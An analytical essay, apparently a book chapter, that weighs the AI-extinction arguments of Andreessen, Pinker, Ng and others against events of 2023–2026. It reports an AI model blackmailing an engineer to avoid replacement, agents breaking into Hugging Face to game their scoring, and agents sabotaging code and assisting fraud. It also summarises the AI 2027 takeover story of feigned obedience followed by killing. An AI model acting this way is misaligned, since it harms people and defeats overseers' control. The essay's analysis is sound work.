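The difference between zero and 0.1% matters for what Andreessen wants governments to do. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) covered his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he opposed any pause in AI development because AI might save lives. If the risk is zero, a pause has no benefit to set against those lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year pause meant that AI failed to prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. If the same pause lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. I made up the 1% and 0.01-point figures, and a pause might not lower the risk at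 all, but even a very small risk would make his conclusion much harder to reach.

### Harm without desire

The main objection to the category argument, like the one to LeCun's view of ambition, is that something can do harm without being alive or wanting anything. A chess program isn't alive and presumably feels nothing when it wins, but it will still take your queen, and if you save the queen, it will look for another way to beat you. Its goal is checkmate in the sense that its moves lead towards checkmate across a wide range of replies. An AI with a goal in this sense could be dangerous if people were in the way.

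Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because "it's not alive". If wants are feelings, something lifeless plausibly has none, but it could still have goals in the sense that a chess program does. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm that June, nominated Andreessen's sentence for an imaginary prize for fitting the most questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions into a few words.

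Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is perhaps the best-known pessimist about AI, had argued years earlier that an AI need not hate people to harm them. In a passage that Arc magazine quotes, he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that it may have another use for the atoms in your body. According to Arc, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, but one can reject that estimate and still accept his point about hatred.

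Andreessen's essay contains a counterexample to the idea that something must be alive to be dangerous. He mentions that fire can burn down entire cities. He could correctly answer that people can usually put a fire out because it doesn't plan, but AI agents do plan, whether or not they feel anything.

In his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs found another difficulty. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but later says that AI is only code and wants nothing. Andreessen might reply that the tutor would only behave as a compassionate person would. But then another AI could behave as a hostile person would, and its lack of real hostility wouldn't help its victims.

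Andreessen's remaining argument, that people control AI, is better than his argument about life. A toaster is fairly safe because it is simple and its owner can unplug it. But whether people control a machine is a matter of fact, and owning it doesn't guarantee control. OpenAI, for example, owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An argument from human control can support a low estimate, as it does for LeCun, but not an estimate of zero.

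In another interview about the essay, which Fortune (2023) reported, Andreessen said that AI might be the most powerful technology ever invented but was still a "technical development" that responds to prompts. This described the chatbots of 2023 well, since they did nothing until somebody typed a question. It describes agents less well. In a May 2026 podcast, Andreessen himself talked about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a new feature called "goal" that let it work unsupervised for more than 24 hours. Whatever the feature is called, Codex has a goal in the sense that matters for safety, because it can keep working towards a result for a day.

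### Andreessen's demand for a test

Andreessen also called the fear of AI unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. This fits badly with the category argument, which would make a test unnecessary. By asking for one, he treats the danger as a factual question, to which the answer might be yes.

The request was still reasonable, and an experiment Anthropic published in 2025 partly met it. Fortune (2025) described a fictional scenario in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 received information that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

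The testers had left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic said that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when they were available. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. It does show that a system with no evolutionary history can act to preserve itself at a person's expense, which Andreessen's essay had ruled out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry had sometimes behaved in similar ways when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas.

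### Stories about dangerous AI

Andreessen discussed the blackmail on the a16z podcast on 11 May 2026. According to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), an online summary of the episode, he said that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to writing by AI "doomers" in Claude's training data. He said the model had learned from their imagined scenarios of an AI turning on people and was now acting them out. He advised first not building "the killer AI", and then not training it on text that says it is supposed to be one. The wording comes from the summary and may not be exactly his.

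Anthropic had said something similar. The Next Web (2026) quoted its researchers as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Language models learn to predict text that includes many stories in which people try to switch off an AI and the AI fights back. A test in which an AI is about to be replaced and has a secret about the engineer responsible looks a lot like one of those stories, so the model continues it the way such stories usually go.

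Andreessen places the blame more narrowly than Anthropic does. Text that portrays AI as evil includes a lot of fiction by people who never thought about AI safety. His own 2023 essay traces the fear of our creations through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. Even if AI safety researchers had written nothing, the internet text used to train models would still have included stories about killer robots.

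If the explanation is right, the blackmail is probably easier to fix than it would be if its cause were unknown. Developers can remove some of these stories from the training data, or add others in which AIs behave well, and then check whether the model still resorts to blackmail.

But the explanation also supports the main objection to the category argument. It describes an AI that harms someone without being alive, hating anyone or having feelings about its own survival, just by imitating a character with those traits. The Next Web argued that a model playing the part of an evil AI does the same damage as a real one. If a model leaks an email that ends an engineer's marriage, the engineer is harmed even if the model was only predicting text.

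Andreessen's advice not to build a killer AI creates a similar problem. In 2023 he treated killer AI as a superstition about mathematics, but his advice in May 2026 implied that a careless developer might produce one by choosing the wrong training data. He may have been joking, and a summary is weak evidence that he changed his view. If he meant it, he was offering a safety measure, which would be unnecessary if killer AI were impossible.

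Amodei has pointed to the same mechanism, but he treats it as a reason for concern. He has said, for example, that the many novels about AI rebellion in the training data might lead a model to expect itself to rebel. He and Andreessen could agree on everything that happened in the test, but they disagree about whether developers will find the next unwanted lesson in the training data before it does serious harm.

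Stories about evil machines also can't explain everything that has gone wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure, in which models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Some of this might come from fiction, but films about robot uprisings rarely show a robot helping an employee report misconduct. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their own scoring program had a more obvious motive, which was to get a higher score. Developers train agents by rewarding success, so removing such stories from the training data would leave that motive in place.

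### Jobs, regulation and China

In his other public conversations in 2026, Andreessen seems to have spoken mainly about the economy and politics. a16z's publicity notes for the episodes mention no probability of catastrophe, but they don't cover everything he said, so he may have given one in passing.

On 3 April, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarised his view that both utopians and doomers are "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of eight billion people is messy. Unlike the argument in his essay, this one is about how fast people and institutions adopt new technology, so evidence can support or undermine it. If doomers are wrong only about the pace, the danger may come later than they expect. That should lower an estimate for the next ten years more than an estimate for the century, but it would not reduce either to zero.

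In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), a May episode of Joe Rogan's podcast, Andreessen said that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. He and Rogan contrasted this with fears about automation and surveillance. His June conversation with the writer Michael Malice, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), came closer to the question of catastrophe. Andreessen explained why large language models differ from earlier visions of AI. They do differ, and the difference helps his case, because many of the older arguments for doom imagined a machine that pursued one goal with no grasp of human values. A language model learns from human writing and absorbs a good deal of ordinary morality, although the blackmail test showed that it absorbs other things too.

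The conversation whose title seemed most relevant to Andreessen's estimate took place on 25 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so his views on the risk now matter for policy as well as investment. According to the announcement, the conversation would move past the "settled question" of whether AI will transform the world to "more substantive questions", such as who will bear the costs and whether institutions can absorb the disruption.

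It may well be settled that AI will transform the world, but the title doesn't address the separate question of whether AI could destroy us. When a16z posted the recording, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) listed its topics, which include productivity, regulation, competition with China, export controls, energy and defence, but not extinction. If Andreessen chose the title, it would be some evidence that he had disengaged from the question of extinction, but CSIS is at least as likely to have chosen it.

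His record in 2026 is mixed. He held his estimate in May, in the sense that he dismissed people alarmed by a model resorting to blackmail. But he doesn't appear to have repeated a number, and some of his reasons now could support a small estimate but not zero. All of these conversations were before the Hugging Face breach in July. If he has answered the question since then, or responded to Coxon's resignation in September, his answer has attracted little attention.

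According to the summary of the May podcast, Andreessen also told listeners that scepticism about what AI can do is now stale if it was formed two years ago, or even six months ago. If the models have changed that much, his June 2023 opinion of their dangers needs checking too. Only his category argument could exempt it, since on that argument it doesn't matter how capable the models become.

He was similarly selective about polls. He dismissed reports of hostility towards AI as a product of leading questions, but cited a ranking by the pollster David Shore in which AI was only the 29th most important issue for Americans. Shore works at Blue Rose Research, whose September poll found that most Americans expect AI to eventually threaten humanity's survival. The two results are compatible, because people can believe in a distant danger and still care more about immediate concerns such as their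 electricity bills.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Much of Andreessen's 2023 essay is about the motives of people who warn about AI. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In his telling, the Baptists of AI believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that keep out competitors. He counted paid AI safety experts among the bootleggers. He conceded that exposing people's motives isn't enough, and that one has to consider their arguments on the merits.

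Andreessen's test for people who warn about AI while building it was to "watch their actions, not their words." Three years later, Coxon's actions matched his warnings when he gave up his job at Anthropic and the shares he was about to receive. Hubinger stayed, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Andreessen could fairly cite Hubinger as an example of the mismatch he had in mind. He could also call Coxon a Baptist, since his theory allows for sincere people who are wrong. But because the theory can explain both those who leave and those who stay, we can't use it to judge whether the danger is real. The test also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain from light regulation.

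Martin Casado, another partner at a16z, also dismissed the risk. In Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, recorded just after the essay came out, they discussed why AI won't destroy the world. a16z re-released the conversation on 5 January 2026 with a new description that presents fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced, so the firm was evidently still happy to be associated with the argument. The re-release is weaker evidence of what Casado himself thought by then, and it came out months before the rogue-agent incidents.

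The entrepreneur Stephen Messer did dismiss the danger after those incidents. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune on 16 October, Messer (2026) wrote that it "is not coming" and that everyone who says otherwise is "selling you something". This is Andreessen's bootlegger argument, but Andreessen accepted that some of the people warning of catastrophe are sincere "Baptists". Coxon is an obvious exception to Messer's claim. Messer doesn't seem to have published an earlier estimate, so we can't tell whether his view has changed.

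## Steven Pinker's arguments, 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and author of popular books on language, the mind and human progress, has argued against fears of an AI catastrophe since at least 2018. His arguments have changed much less than AI systems have in that time. He has defended his view in a book, in interviews and in long exchanges with people who disagree, whereas Andreessen's main statement on the subject is a single essay. Pinker's longest defence appeared in November 2026, after the rogue-agent incidents and the warnings from Anthropic's staff.

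### *Enlightenment Now* and the paperclip machine

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that reason and science have made life longer, safer and richer. One chapter covers threats to human existence that he thinks people exaggerate. He calls the fear of AI a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug" in the book, according to *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

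In the 1990s many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that computers would fail when they read 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years fixing the fault, so the fear may have been a false alarm or their work may have averted a disaster. Some countries that had prepared very little also had few problems, which supports Pinker's view that it was a false alarm. But the analogy supports his view of AI only if AI would also turn out harmless without much preparation.

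In January 2019 Pinker replied to an attack on the book in Salon. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) includes his answer to a thought experiment in which a powerful machine built only to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker agreed that such a machine might wreak havoc, and said that this is why nobody would build one. He wrote that engineers never design complex technology to pursue one goal at any cost, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

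Pinker also criticised Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has warned about AI. Russell had listed five ways people will manage the risks, and Pinker took these as reasons to think the fears were ill-conceived. But food processors have guards because someone worried that users would cut their fingers, and Russell is asking people to worry about AI in the same way.

Pinker also objects that the warnings themselves do harm. In *Doomsday not coming*, he blamed the arms race of the 1960s on an imaginary "missile gap" and pointed out that the United States justified invading Iraq by the mere possibility of a nuclear attack. He added that people have a limited budget of money, brainpower and anxiety. His book cites a 2013 survey in four countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves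 and their loved ones. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* called the book's phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* objected that Pinker offers no way to weigh these psychological harms against the catastrophes. The harms Pinker describes, like the depression among students that LeCun complained about, have no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is.

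### The 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson

In June 2022 Pinker debated the future of language models with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever if you want to win is stupid if you want to lose. He argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that intelligence is not a single substance that a computer could have vastly more of than we do. He predicted that there would be "no omnipotent superintelligence" and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets". He gave no number, but he didn't hedge, so this counts as a near-zero estimate.

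Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence but gave the example of a computer that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, only a thousand times faster. He then added sped-up copies of other geniuses, all able to talk to one another, and said they would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth.

Pinker replied that speed is of limited use because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra assumption doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more assumptions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answered that his imaginary machine had Einstein's talent for knowing which theories to try, in addition to the thousandfold speed.

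Pinker's other reply was better. Scientists have to wait for telescopes, laboratories and clinical trials, which don't run any faster because somebody is thinking faster. If a share *w* of the time in a research project goes on such waiting, thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/1000)

The project goes only about twice as fast when *w* is 50%, but about 91 times as fast when *w* is 1%. The argument therefore holds well in fields like drug development, but hardly at all in mathematics, where *w* is close to zero. Breaking into computers is closer to mathematics than to drug development, because an attacker usually learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked. AI research is in between, because training a large model takes weeks or months.

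A month later, Aaronson (2022) printed Pinker's comparison of superintelligence to Superman in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker wrote that anyone can define Superman's powers and would recognise them on sight, but that we will almost certainly never meet him, because he comes from human imagination and not from an understanding of how things work. He added that steroids make people faster and stronger, but nobody expects larger doses to produce X-ray vision.

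Aaronson saw this as a significant shift. He had taken Pinker to be saying that the idea of superintelligence made no sense, and now Pinker seemed to be saying that the idea made sense but superintelligence was physically impossible. Aaronson thought this was harder to defend, because it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were near the limit of what physics allows. The width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses had both limited brain size, he argued, and evolution had no reason to make us good at algebraic number theory.

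### Two letters and an essay

Pinker's dispute with Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began on 20 September 2026. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. Annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, he wrote on X, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," and challenged Pinker to a public debate anywhere, at any time.

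Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He said that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who persuades an audience. He praised Alexander and apologised for any offence, but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

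Pinker repeated his dismissal in the letter after a summer of rogue-agent incidents, so he kept his estimate. But this time he dismissed "most" scenarios, whereas in 2022 he had made no exceptions. Although the change may just be politeness, it leaves open which scenarios he would take seriously, and the total risk depends on those.

Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (6 October 2026) answered Pinker's arguments and then attacked his conduct, calling his public writing on AI "dishonorable". Alexander had complained that Pinker spread claims that Alexander and others fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Pinker said that he criticised ideas, not people. His record falls somewhere between these two accounts. In a 2023 statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023),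 he criticised how a group reasons, saying that the people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the effective altruism movement.

On 23 November, Pinker published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Four days later he talked about the same subject with the writer Michael Shermer in the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). They discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where estimates of the odds of human extinction come from.

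### Is intelligence a quantity?

In his letter, Pinker first accuses people who worry about AI of treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing AI. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replied that his argument doesn't require anything that ambitious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human level.

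Alexander also argued against Pinker using psychology, Pinker's own field. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker accepts that *g* exists in people. Researchers have since found something similar in rats and primates, and Alexander says the pattern holds for AI too, because the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

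Pinker had answered a version of this in 2022 by comparing *g* to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, he argued, but that doesn't explain how an engine works, and you can't build a supercar by extrapolating the rating. This is a fair warning about explanation, but a buyer can still learn a lot from the ratings about whether next year's cars will be better.

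The position did not change in the November essay. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir".

Pinker may be right that abilities differ from one another, but that doesn't rule out the danger. Suppose an AI is far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and research, but hopeless at looking after a baby. It could be extremely dangerous without being omniscient or intelligent across the board. Pinker needs to show that no machine will acquire the particular set of abilities that would make it dangerous, and his general point doesn't show this.

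### Where an AI's goals come from

Pinker's separate argument about motives doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. He made it in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, apparently from late 2023. Deutsch, a physicist, thought that a truly general AI would be a person and might revolt if we enslaved it. Pinker asked why it would care. He said a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a brilliant machine could serve us contentedly forever unless somebody gave it a desire for freedom.

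Many worried researchers share Pinker's premise that goals are independent of intelligence. If so, greater intelligence won't make an AI kind, and its behaviour depends on the goals it ends up with. Pinker's conclusion follows only if people choose those goals successfully. He wrote in 2022 that goals must be "exogenously built into a system". That is true of a thermostat, but developers of modern AI don't write the goals in. They reward good results during training and hope that the model learns what they meant. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

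The Hugging Face breach supports Alexander here, since OpenAI never intended its agents to pursue a better score at other people's expense.

Walker raised the related objection that the most reckless developer matters more than the typical one, especially in a race. Pinker answered that sophisticated systems require large networks of people, who face the ordinary constraints on any company, and that a teenager in his basement is unlikely to defeat every technology company and government. Those constraints did not prevent the 2026 breach, which involved agents from one of the largest developers in the world. They may have helped afterwards, since OpenAI disclosed that incident and many others.

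### Chips and electricity

According to Robbins, Pinker also argues in the November essay that AI's dependence on people to make its chips and generate its electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander thinks people will hand power over to AI themselves.

AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it will kill everyone soon, since an AI that wiped out the engineers would shortly lose its power supply. But the *AI 2027* passage that Pinker quotes at the start of his essay already accounts for this. In that story, the AI appears obedient while it fills empty land with factories and solar panels, and it releases its biological weapons only when it no longer needs anyone. Judging the story requires guessing whether governments would let AI run that much industry. Companies would have a motive to allow it if the factories were profitable.

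The argument is also stronger against extinction than against other kinds of existential catastrophe. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge.

### Predictions about the next model

Alexander's most damaging charge is that Pinker kept expecting AI to stop improving. He cites three occasions.

The first is from 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2. Alexander says Pinker thought it implausible then that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. If that account is fair, GPT-3 proved him wrong within about a year. Pinker partly confirmed this in 2022, when he said that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

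In 2022 Pinker considered whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected examples, such as a model's failure to add one trophy to two. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker wrote, because he thought that huge amounts of training data could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. (His 2026 letter says that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, but here he disagreed with him by name.) GPT-4 could count the trophies. Although later models still make mistakes, Pinker's forecast was wrong in substance. He had hedged it, however, and forecasts hedged in this way should be wrong fairly often.

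He did worse with a remark he didn't hedge. He argued that GPT-3 had no way to represent what a person intends to say, and said "that's why no one is using GPT-3" to answer email or write a legal brief. Within a year or so, many people were using its successors for both tasks. Those models still learned mainly by predicting text, so he had misjudged what that method could do.

In 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". He noted that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Whether progress is exponential depends on the measure. A test score can't keep doubling once it nears 100%, but METR's time horizons have grown exponentially.

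How much should these failures change his estimate of extinction? They bear on the chance that very capable AI arrives, and say much less about what such AI would do. Suppose that in 2022 Pinker gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms people at most important work this century, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it came. His p(doom) would have been

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. If the progress since then raised the first figure to 80%, the result would be 0.8%. That is sixteen times as high but still near zero, so Pinker could have been badly wrong about capabilities and still reasonably hold a near-zero estimate. He would, however, have to rely almost entirely on his arguments about goals and careful engineering. In 2022 he relied heavily on the claim that superintelligence would never exist.

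Pinker's failed predictions that the models would disappoint also count a little against his general theory, because he used the same account of intelligence to predict that no superintelligence would appear. In 2022 Aaronson named abilities to watch for by the end of the decade, including original mathematical proofs. As Alexander pointed out, an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

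Pinker made a similar criticism in November, noting that 2027 was about six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had called it the "modal (most likely) year". But the most likely year for an event can come well before the date by which the event is more likely than not. A forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030. The most likely year is then 2027, although the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. In the *AI 2027* story, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 but doesn't kill people until mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against the forecast's timing, but it wouldn't settle much about extinction.

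### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker doesn't appear to have given his own p(doom). When Walker asked him whether such a number was legitimate, Pinker said that putting a number on one's confidence is generally a useful discipline, and praised forecasters who do it and people who bet on their beliefs. But he doubted that there was any basis for a number for AI killing us all, and said that where people have "spectacular ignorance" they may in effect be "picking numbers at random".

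In November Pinker applied this doubt to Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. He remarked that this made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

The Rubio comparison shows how large Alexander's figure is. But traders who misjudge the nomination will lose money, and they can look at many earlier contests, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out. Alexander's figure is therefore less reliable, though it could be either too high or too low.

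Ignorance doesn't support the word "preposterous" either, just as it didn't support LeCun's 0.01%. Pinker might answer that he is ignorant about the total risk but confident that particular stories are far-fetched. That is coherent, but it doesn't show that the total is near zero. If AI could destroy us in 30 different ways, each with a one in 1,000 chance, he could fairly call every one of them far-fetched, and the total risk would still be about 3%.

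His 2023 statement in Marginal Revolution contains a better argument. He said that worried people build long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another", and such chains do lose probability quickly. If a catastrophe needs six things to be true, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the probability is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. At 80% per step it is 26%, about what Alexander believes. The two men could therefore accept the same chain and disagree only about how dubious each step is. That would be a much more useful thing for them to argue about than whether the conclusion sounds absurd.

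### What Pinker accepts

Pinker has never said that AI is harmless. In 2022 he listed as dangers mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems that criminals use to deceive people. He expected a different mix of "policies and patches" to deal with each danger, as with falls, fires and drownings. Those examples are reassuring because one person's fall doesn't cause a million others, the way one infection can lead to millions more in a pandemic.

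Pinker made a bigger concession when Walker asked about malevolent people. He suggested that somebody might use AI to engineer a "supervirus", and he said of whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers, "I think we don't know the answer." Like Andreessen's, his dismissal applies mainly to AI that turns on us by itself. It is hard to see how he could keep his total estimate below 1% if he doesn't know who would win, unless he thinks enough people would survive even a successful attack for humanity to recover.

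By autumn 2026, Pinker's position on AI safety was fairly conventional. The subtitle of his September letter says the dangers of AI are real, and the subtitle of his November essay distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. In Robbins's account, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. Pinker's proposed safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power.

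Their choice of remedies reflects their estimates. Liability works well against ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage will take more care. But liability can't compensate anyone for an extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so developers have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Someone who considers those outcomes preposterous can accept that weakness.

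## Andrew Ng, Grady Booch and Arvind Narayanan: comparisons and refusals

Pinker doubts that anyone has a basis for putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI, and some other critics have argued for years without giving one. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, has relied on a comparison with Mars and an experiment with GPT-4. The software engineer Grady Booch used a comparison from physics that amounts to a probability of zero. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor decline to give a probability because they think nobody's estimate is reliable enough to guide policy.

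### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, Robohub's *The case against killer robots* shared an interview that Ng gave as chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Jezebel's copy of the interview, he explained that a crowded Mars might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but working on it now wouldn't be productive. He said some AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about something so far away.

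Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

Ng's comparison is about timing. A crowded Mars isn't especially improbable if we wait long enough, so someone could agree with everything Ng said and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next thousand years at 30%. His remarks imply a near-zero estimate only for the next few decades.

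He also claimed that nobody could usefully prepare yet, and in 2015 he may well have been right. Even Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much. But the work stops being premature once there is something to study, and researchers now have agents that deceive people and break into computers. That took about a decade rather than centuries.

### The GPT-4 test

In December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". The following week his newsletter article, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, described an experiment with GPT-4 (Ng, 2023). GPT-4 let users supply functions, which are pieces of software the model could decide to run. Ng supplied one that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans were their biggest cause.

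GPT-4 never called the function, although Ng tried many versions of the prompt. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng had given the model a harmless goal and made mass murder available as a means of reaching it. Business Today (2023) reported that the model had refused to come up with a plan to wipe out humanity, but Ng hadn't asked for one.

That makes it a fair test of the old worry, which Pinker also discusses, about a machine that single-mindedly makes paperclips. A model learns from human writing that people who want lower emissions don't want a nuclear war. Ng concluded that the chance of an AI wiping us out by accident, while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal, was "vanishingly small".

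The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. When something hasn't happened in *n* independent tries, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below

3 ÷ n

A hundred tries would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and Ng would need about three million to lower that limit to one in a million. He didn't say how many he made. He may also have learned little new from many of them, because similar prompts to the same model aren't independent.

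Most worried researchers would also have expected GPT-4 to pass. Suppose a sceptic had predicted this with 99% confidence and a worried researcher with 95%. The result is then only about 1.04 times as probable on the sceptic's view (0.99 ÷ 0.95), which gives anyone almost no reason to change sides. Ng was right to look for a failure, because it would have been far more informative.

The design left out most of what worries people about more capable systems. GPT-4 made a single decision, and the catastrophic option was clearly labelled. An agent on a long project makes thousands of decisions, and the harmful ones may look like ordinary steps towards finishing the job. Anthropic's blackmail test came closer to these concerns because it gave the model a reason to do harm.

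Ng also wrote that models at the time understood that they should normally "obey the law and avoid doing harm". In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, even though they presumably knew about laws against hacking, which appear throughout their training text. Ng's test measured how one chatbot behaved in 2023, before developers had trained agents like these.

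### Ng on bioweapons

Ng thought the doomsday risk that deserved more study was deliberate misuse, above all an attack with a biological weapon. He had seen no evidence that AI would make the whole process of planning, experimenting, manufacturing and launching much more efficient. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that is also behind Pinker's argument about slow laboratories. If a tool speeds up a step that makes up 10% of the work, at least 90% of the work remains.

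This is correct about effort, but would-be attackers often fail because they can't do one of the steps at all. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of managing each. The chance of completing all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

An AI that makes one step certain only doubles this chance to about 6%, which fits Ng's intuition, but one that raises every step to 90% increases it to 59%. The result depends on how many of the steps AI can help with. Ng was describing the chatbots of 2023, and he accepted that evidence could change his answer. If models exposed knowledge that was hard to get elsewhere, he wrote, there would be a case for keeping it out of their training data. He also wanted companies that make biological organisms to screen their customers more carefully.

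So Ng, like Andreessen and Pinker, dismisses the risk that AI will destroy us of its own accord more firmly than the risk that people will use AI to do it. He applies "vanishingly small" only to accidents, and he has never given a number for the total risk.

### Ng in September 2026

Ng held his estimate through the summer of 2026. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ng also saw the warnings as a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation, and that he had told the Senate forum the same in 2023.

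Ng's emphasis has changed, however. In 2015 he stressed how far away the danger was, and in 2023 how well behaved the models were. By 2026 both claims were harder to defend, and he was talking about the motives of the people giving the warnings. He may still believe all three arguments, but his conclusion has stayed the same while his reasons for it have changed, which is some reason to be suspicious of it.

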